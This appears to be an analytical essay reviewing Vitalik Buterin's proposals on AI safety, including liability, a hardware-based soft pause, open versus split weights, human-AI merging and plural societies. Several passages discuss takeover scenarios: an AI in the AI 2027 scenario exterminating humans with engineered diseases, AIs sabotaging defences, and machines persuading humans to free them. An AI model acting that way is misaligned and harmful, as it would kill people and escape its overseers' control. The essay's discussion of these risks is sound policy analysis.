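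In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin explained how the balance might fail. If every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, someone discovers a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that gets a hundred times more out of the same computing power, and uses it to find the next improvements before anybody else. Diffusion cannot help much then, because the race ends before rivals can copy anything. His programme therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves, which nobody controls.

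### If there is only one try

A sudden leap could also leave defenders without a second chance. This happens in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. An AI secretly infects most of the world with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin replied that July in "My response to AI 2027", which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* to add comments.

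Buterin accepts the scenario's very rapid progress for the sake of argument but questions its ending. He argues that a world whose AI can cure most diseases should also have much better defences. He suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission by a factor of four, instant testing by a factor of three, and a simple boost to people's immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of 18, about enough to stop measles, where one case can infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. He also doubts that hacking or mass persuasion would reliably succeed against people who had capable AI on their side.

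The factors are rough guesses about natural infections, and an attacker would design around known defences. A bigger problem is that the most capable AIs act together in the scenario, so the systems planning the attack would also design the vaccines and testing devices, and could make them badly. Having hundreds of AI companies might not prevent this if they all train similar models on similar data. Buterin's reply works much better if diffusion has already produced several capable AIs with different loyalties.

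### Buying time

In case superintelligence arrives before the defences are ready, Buterin proposes two temporary measures, and he admits that both have holes.

Buterin prefers legal liability because it does not tie the law to today's technology. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin would put liability first on users, to encourage developers to build tools that follow a person's intentions rather than agents that act independently. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most original suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do serious harm. This would give data centres and biology laboratories a strong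 reason to secure their machines.

Liability is better suited to costly accidents than to the danger that most worries Buterin's critics. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that expects to control the world has little reason to fear a court. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

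Buterin would support the soft pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak. In one version, manufacturers put a secure chip in every industrial-scale AI machine, but not in consumer devices. A machine keeps running only if it receives a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies cannot shut down one company's hardware while they keep another's running.

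This would create a central power, although a much narrower one than the world government Buterin fears. The three bodies could not tell an AI what to do or exempt their friends from a shutdown. But because all three must sign, any one of them could stop nearly all industrial AI by not signing. Once banks and hospitals depended on AI, threatening to do so would give that body strong leverage to extract concessions. A two-out-of-three rule would remove this veto, but then two bodies could keep the machines running through an emergency that only the third had recognised.

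A pause would also favour anyone with machines outside the scheme, and a government that secretly made chips without the lock could gain a decisive lead. Buterin proposes random inspections, which would have to reach chip factories and military data centres in every major country. He still prefers a shared limit to the plan of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States races ahead and then forces China to accept limits. A shared limit is fairer and gives other countries less reason to race, but it needs an agreement among rivals, which Aschenbrenner's plan tries to do without. The limit would also be temporary, since Buterin expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers within about five years.

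### Cyber-defence in 2026

Two announcements from late 2026 allow a better test of Buterin's optimism about software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, whereas an ordinary test tries only some, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This kind of work used to be extremely slow, with experts needing about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

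Buterin had named formal verification as a promising defence in 2025, and this result is about as good as he could have hoped for. It also fits his second test, because anyone with a proof can run the checker without trusting the company that produced it. However, the same report warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, which is partly why defenders need these proofs.

A proof also covers only what its authors chose to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate a program into formal mathematics and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not establish that the program is correct. As proofs get cheaper, the hard part becomes writing down what the software should do and which assumptions it can rely on. (They work for a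 company that sells verification.)

The second announcement concerned one of those assumptions. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The mathematics itself is at fault, so proving that a library implements an encryption method correctly does not protect against these weaknesses.

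Defenders were lucky that careful researchers found the weaknesses, that the companies see no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer post-quantum standards, which the findings do not affect, are already available as a replacement. But replacing cryptography takes time, and two companies finding such weaknesses separately suggests that others could too. Buterin's own proposals also depend on sound cryptography, because the soft pause would fail if someone could forge the weekly signatures.

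The companies' handling of the discovery fits Buterin's politics less well. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. This was probably the safest choice, but it let a very small group decide what everyone else could know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead, which is the kind of lead Buterin wants to shrink.

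### Open weights and split weights

Buterin's proposals of November 2026 therefore face a harder test than his earlier ones. EconoTimes reports that they combine public access to AI models with widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. In the essay, Buterin sympathises with companies in China and elsewhere that release open weights. Critics call some of them "distillation attackers" because they train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, an insult he finds hard to take seriously. Distillation is a form of diffusion, much like taking apart a competitor's product.

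He also suggests what EconoTimes calls a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions. In a simple version, one country might hold the first layers of a network and another country the rest, so that neither could run or copy the whole model alone. Like the three signatures, this prevents any one party from owning the whole model but gives each holder a veto.

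Publishing a model's weights defeats the purpose of splitting them among several holders, since anyone can then download the whole model. Buterin's essay offers a way to reconcile the two ideas. In its last part, he considers how he would pursue AI safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to open weights. Splitting seems to belong there, as a way to avoid a single owner even on his opponents' assumptions. A combined policy could open ordinary models and split the most dangerous ones, but someone would have to decide which models were too dangerous to open.

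The main objection to open weights is misuse. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily. Developers also cannot recall a model after a dangerous ability is discovered. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander describes the worry about hacking and the usual reply that criminals will get such models anyway and everyone else can use them for protection. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, likewise argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. This reply is strongest for a hospital or water company that can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, and weaker for one that cannot install the fixes quickly.

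How far open models lag behind closed ones therefore matters a great deal. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks the gap is probably widening in AI research and general intelligence, if one includes the models that companies keep for internal use. A wider gap gives defenders more time to prepare, but it also gives the leading companies more of the power that Buterin wants to spread.

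The cryptography case shows how little time a delay of four to seven months can give defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to the new standards and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. If open models became able to find the same weaknesses after that delay, it could happen at about the time these two companies, among the best prepared in the world, finished protecting themselves, and before many hospitals and local governments had.

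## Diverse societies, human agency and otherness

Buterin thinks people would lose something important if they did not run their own future, even if it were comfortable and whoever ran it treated them well. He also wants many kinds of society to survive, because he thinks every existing society could be much better.

### A kind AI in charge

For his 2023 essay, Buterin asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in Iain Banks's novels, where humans live alongside superintelligent AIs called Minds. The humans are healthy and comfortable and could live indefinitely, but most choose to die at about 400, apparently out of boredom.

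Buterin objects that the Minds are completely in charge. He quotes the writer Gavin Leech, who points out that humans who do something important in the novels are nearly always acting for a Mind. Other humans have to create their own stakes, for example by ordering the Mind not to catch them if they fall off a cliff. Buterin found even the important jobs contrived. He asked ChatGPT why the Minds did not do everything themselves, and its answers did not impress him. He concludes that humans in a friendly world run by superintelligence can hardly be anything but pets.

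"Pets" is a loaded word for people who can argue, refuse and leave. Leech also thinks that few people want to be needed so much that they would give up the Culture's comforts, and most people alive today have no say in the great decisions of their time either. A better argument comes from Buterin's 2025 account of human agency. It has a negative part, that nobody (including a superintelligent bot) interferes with people's ability to shape their own lives, and a positive part, that people have the knowledge and resources to do so. The Culture's humans have plenty of resources, but they are free from interference only as long as the Minds want them to be.

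In Star Trek, human crews give orders to very capable computers. Buterin finds this arrangement pleasant but unstable, a stage that might come a decade before starships fly themselves and no longer need wide hallways or artificial gravity for a crew. A human commander would be less intelligent and less informed than the machine. So if civilisations compete at all, he expects those that give humans a smaller role to outperform those where humans insist on control. The machines might also persuade humans to free them. Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, with plenty of time to persuade the child to sign a release.

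The story about the child assumes that the machine wants to be free, which a well-designed one might not. The argument from competition is stronger because it applies even to a perfectly obedient ship, which would still lose to one that never had to wait for orders. Polytheistic AI would not solve this problem, since people could be the pets of a stable group of AIs as easily as of one.

### From tool to union

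Buterin's solution, which he says is far from original, is to make people part of the superintelligence. The first step is to use AI as a tool. Most image generators take one instruction and do the rest, but in some newer software the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. Buterin also likes the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI into separate parts for planning, acting and interpreting information, with human feedback between them. He thinks keeping people involved is also safer, because people who take part in each decision have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI. In his 2025 essay, Buterin asks developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind" rather than new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life. Mecha are the giant robots that pilots wear in Japanese science fiction.

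The next step is a closer connection through virtual reality, sensors that read the electrical signals in muscles, and brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. In the last step, person and machine become a single, tightly coupled mind. Biologists might improve the brain directly, and people might eventually upload their minds to computers. Buterin admits that this gets weird, but he thinks something like it is necessary because someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and nobody using tools by hand could keep up with it.

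That figure is a problem for his middle step. In one second, such a machine would do almost 17 minutes of thinking at human speed. A better connection would let a person reply sooner but not think faster, so the human half would still slow the machine down. Competition would then favour systems without the human half, just as it favours starships without crews. The plan therefore depends on its last and most speculative step, in which the human mind speeds up.

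Buterin calls uploading the ultimate physical defence, because people could protect themselves by making backups. But a backup only protects a person from being destroyed. Whoever controlled the computer running an uploaded mind could still copy, alter or imprison it, which would be a worse concentration of power than any he describes. He sees a similar danger in brain-computer interfaces, and wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of closed companies. He answers fears of a divide between enhanced and unenhanced people by saying that one already exists between those who can use ChatGPT and those who can't, but the comparison is weak because a person can learn to use ChatGPT in an afternoon.

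The first step does not depend on the others, and much of its value would remain if people never merged with anything. The May 2026 interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a more modest goal, "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that help people stay safe and coordinate without taking away their freedom. It also covers the risks of relying too much on AI.

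### Diversity as "soul"

In "Balance of power", Buterin notices that people call companies soulless for two reasons. Some companies do harm, for example by polluting a river or getting users addicted. Others make the world duller, by making every city look the same or releasing ten films with similar plots. He uses "soul" to mean diversity. He thinks both problems have the same causes. Companies share the profit motive, and they all move in the same direction unless something opposes it. A large company also has more to gain from reshaping its surroundings. He argues that Starbucks has done far more to make cities alike than a hundred competitors, each a hundredth of its size, would have together.

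This definition is incomplete, since a hundred casinos with different themes would still ruin gamblers, but it explains why Buterin is not satisfied with competition. If regulators split Starbucks into a hundred chains, all of them would still pursue profit, and his argument requires some to pursue other goals as well. He has the same worry about civil society, which he values when many associations pursue their own purposes but fears when millions of people unite behind one leader.

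Small and varied groups may still lose to large ones that pool their resources. Weyl and Tang's Plurality programme is meant to give people with different aims the advantages of a large group without imposing a single goal. A related tool, Polis, lets people vote on each other's short statements and uses software to identify those supported by groups that usually disagree. Buterin hopes such methods will help open-source communities and alliances of countries compete with larger, centralised rivals. These methods are better at finding overlooked agreement than at settling conflicts over something only one side can have.

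Buterin objects to actors with a will of their own becoming dominant, but he accepts some uniformity. Few people mind that English is so dominant or that the whole internet uses the same protocols, and nobody can use either to give orders. He draws the moral rule that people should try to do good and make others more capable, but should not seek hegemony.

### Zuzalu and the thousand societies

In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) observes that people tend to think of places and their cultures as fixed. They might move to San Francisco for its AI scene or to Berlin for its hackers, but they seldom try to start a new place. Earlier that year, he had brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months to see if an online network could become a real community. The participants came from Ethereum, longevity research, AI and the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason more clearly.

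In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), Buterin looked back on the experiment. He thinks 200 people was a good size because smaller groups formed within it, including runners, researchers and people who cooked hotpot and sang karaoke. He also liked the length, because two months is long enough to become part of a person's life rather than a break from it, as a week would be. Later events of this kind tended to become shorter, smaller and more generic, until they were close to ordinary conferences. Organisers also lost interest in new forms of government, because anyone unhappy could start another event.

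Zuzalu is good evidence that strangers with common interests can live together happily for two months, but weak evidence about whether they could raise children together, care for people who cannot pay their way, or live through a serious conflict.

Buterin now wants more permanent communities, partly because he is dissatisfied with three common attitudes to culture. Leaders who try to impose a culture often fail, as the energy company Enron did when it declared integrity one of its values, and they can easily convince themselves that their own culture entitles them to dominate others. People who want to preserve every tradition also preserve harmful ones. He argues that leaving everything to individual choice leads to the same drinks and buildings everywhere, because one person alone cannot create clean air or an environment that encourages healthy habits.

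His alternative has three parts:

- **Tribes** are communities with a shared history and way of life, often spread over several countries.
- **Hubs** are permanent places where a tribe can live by its values, for example with its own farm or with computers whose hardware anyone can inspect.
- **Zones** are areas with some freedom to make their own laws.

A hub inside a city can be tiny because its residents can use the city's services. Buterin thinks a great size for a hub outside a city would be about 2,600 people. That is the population of Longyearbyen, in the far north of Norway, which has an airport, a hospital, a school and about ten restaurants. When he visited Próspera, a zone in Honduras with about 100 residents, there was only one restaurant within walking distance.

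A zone could also try laws that a whole country would not risk. It might let people do dangerous things if an insurer agreed to pay for any harm, or admit immigrants based on their work history and who vouches for them rather than their nationality. Bhutan is building a city on its border with India to attract foreign business while protecting the culture of the rest of the country.

These societies would need land, enough members, time and some legal autonomy to differ. They would also have to share some rules. Buterin wants cultures to compete without violence and people to be free to choose among them. When people disagree about how to live, he has "a bias toward solutions where both versions exist at least somewhere". He would much rather see an ideologue build a small community and try to attract volunteers than take over a government.

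Zones depend on their host countries, however. Buterin thinks a country should not be able to abolish a zone whenever its politics change, and suggests giving each government a limited power to raise or lower the zone's privileges. Próspera pays Honduras 12% of its tax revenue, but the country still repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024.

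The economist Robin Hanson doubts that Buterin's communities will produce much real variety. In *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, he argues that food and clothes vary easily, but attitudes to family, fertility, death and war usually change only across whole societies. Testing new attitudes would require many groups that adopt a complete way of life, shut out outside influence and keep their children in the group for generations. He thinks Buterin's communities are far too open, and that even a hundred times more of them would be far too few. Hanson expects experiments in government to be more productive, though he thinks even those will probably fail.

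Hanson's objection reveals a conflict between Buterin's wish for diverse societies and his wish for people to be free to choose among them. A group that shuts out the world can become very different, but its children may never learn that they have a choice. If everyone is free to leave and knows enough to do so, the differences will probably be shallower. Buterin can accept this because he promises only a world that is "somewhat more dynamic" and gives people more options, though such a world would be much less diverse than his title suggests.

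### Carlsmith on otherness and control

In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays from 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how the wish for a good future can become a wish to control everything unlike us. He starts with what he calls deep atheism, a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence in itself. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear of misaligned AI. If evolution and markets operate without regard for anyone's welfare, and a very intelligent mind can have any goal, then it seems the future will be good only if someone with good values controls it.

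Other people may also fail this test. Small differences in values could matter enormously if each person had the power to remake the universe, so fewer and fewer people are fit to be trusted. Carlsmith finds a similar wish for control in "Meditations on Moloch", which Scott Alexander wrote long before he defended Plan C. Alexander argues there that competition rewards whoever gives up other values for power. His remedy is "to install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He knows this risks another Stalin, but Carlsmith thinks he still accepts much of that risk.

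Carlsmith looks for an alternative in ordinary liberal ethics. He imagines kind, law-abiding people whose one odd habit is spending their money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone. He contrasts them with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. Both want paperclips, but the AI also violates other people's boundaries, which justifies using force against it. Carlsmith concludes that having different values is not enough to make someone an enemy.

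He and Buterin both distrust people who seize control in the name of good values, and both think that how people treat those who disagree with them is a large part of ethics. Both also draw on Alexander's earlier essays defending liberal tolerance, which may explain some of the resemblance. This comparison is an interpretation and does not imply that either influenced the other.

They differ more about who the others are. Buterin calls humans "the brightest star" because, of everything known in the universe, only they sometimes make an earnest effort to be good. He says that cats don't give up mice on principle, and that the Sun has no concern for life and will make the Earth too hot for it in about a billion years. If earthly life survives that, he expects human inventions such as space travel and geoengineering to be the reason. His view is human-centred, but he also considers the way people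 treat animals to get meat humanity's largest moral catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives more weight to an attitude he calls "green". *On green* associates it with nature, tradition and a willingness to receive the world instead of directing it. Green respect for a forest goes beyond protecting the interests of the animals in it. But Carlsmith does not oppose technology, and in the final essay he praises growth, strength and the fight against disease, and defends a "humanism" close to Buterin's. The difference is that he thinks non-humans could be humanists too, even AIs whose values differ from ours.

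Another reason geoengineering is an awkward case for Buterin is that the Earth has one climate, so whoever sets its temperature sets it for everybody, including people who wanted to leave it alone. By his own second test, he would need to explain who controls the system.

Carlsmith and Buterin differ most clearly on AI. Carlsmith argues that if people already share the world with AIs that matter morally, those AIs should plausibly have some say in its future, and that excluding them just because they are not human would be prejudice. Buterin would rather not create independent AI minds. If every AI is a tool or part of a person, there is no separate AI to claim a say.

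This is more defensible than it sounds. Carlsmith agrees that people should not create such beings until they are much better prepared, and it is hardly generous to create a mind and refuse it a say. But he worries that companies will create them anyway, and Buterin's preference for tools offers no guidance on how to treat them. Merging would also produce new others. A person who thinks a thousand times faster might find an unenhanced neighbour harder to understand than any foreigner, and a pluralist like Buterin would then have to protect the neighbour.

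### Can slower societies survive?

Buterin's argument about Star Trek is a problem for his vision of a thousand societies. If civilisations that sideline humans outperform the rest, a community that keeps people in charge may fall further behind each year.

Buterin's direct answer is for people to merge with AI so that they can keep up. This helps only those who agree to it, and a diverse world should have room for those who refuse. A better reply follows from his argument about mountains, although he does not apply it to this problem. A society that is hard to conquer can survive even if it is less efficient than its neighbours. Freedom can also be an advantage in itself. Carlsmith notes that many European scientists, including Germans, ended up working on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis.

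But a society that can defend itself against invasion can still be outbid. In another version of Carlsmith's story, the paperclip enthusiasts are so productive that they lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth. Nobody attacks the others, who keep their homes but lose nearly all influence over the future. A human-run society could lose its influence to an economy of AIs in the same way, and it would need some rule about land, energy or political power to prevent this.

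### Who keeps the peace?

Any such rule needs enforcement, as do the rules against violence and against holding members captive. Carlsmith says that liberalism needs hard power to defend itself. The problem gets worse if technology lets more and more groups cause a global catastrophe, since a single dangerous society could then destroy the others.

Buterin replies by distinguishing a government that maintains the rules of the game from one that plays to win, and he wants states to stay as close as possible to the first role. Better defences would also leave an enforcer with less to do. He suggests that others give actors who hoard technology a choice between sharing it at a reasonable pace and losing access to everyone else's.

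The distinction between making rules and choosing goals is sound, since a court can forbid murder without telling people how to live. But Buterin concedes that a government facing an attack may have to pursue goals of its own for a while. His example is the Roman dictator, who held great power only until an emergency was over. This precedent is discouraging, because Julius Caesar eventually had himself made dictator for life. Cutting off an offender is safer, but it works only if the offender needs something from the others, and a country with enough chips, energy and capable AI might not.

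### Missing most of the value

A world that solved both problems could still turn out badly. In "Better Futures" (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill argues that a future that avoids catastrophe could still fall far short of the best one. One reason is that its value may depend on many things, such as how people treat animals and digital minds and how they use the resources of space. Suppose five such things matter, and civilisation gets each of them 70% right. If the scores multiply, the result is about 17% of what was possible. Many societies making their own choices might never get them all right.

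Carlsmith accepts a version of this worry. He thinks it would be "a catastrophic waste of potential" if nearly all the universe's resources became paperclips, even lawfully. He adds that a society could respect property and pass its laws democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. So tolerance is not enough, and people who care about such things need enough power to preserve them.

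The best pluralist reply is that nobody knows the target well enough to direct everyone towards it. A single planner who is badly wrong about one of the five things will be wrong everywhere, while separate societies can notice each other's mistakes. Buterin makes a similar case for starting small and learning from results, but he applies it to laws and cultures, not to the value of the whole future. MacAskill's series explores a second reply, which is trade. If one group cares most about wilderness on Earth and another about creating happy lives in distant galaxies, each can give up what it values less and get most of what it wants. MacAskill doesn't advocate a single planner either, and sees concentrated power as one of the main dangers.

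Neither reply guarantees a good result. Societies learn from each other only if the better ones survive long enough to be copied, and competition may favour the strongest instead. Trade can also break down if some groups make threats. But the objection does not by itself justify a planner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner has a 10% chance of achieving the best possible future and otherwise achieves nothing. On average, the planner achieves 10% of that future's value. A plural world that reliably puts 20% of its resources to excellent use achieves 20%. The planner does better only if its chance of success is above 20%, and anyone who claims that much confidence also has to explain how others could correct the plan if it was wrong.
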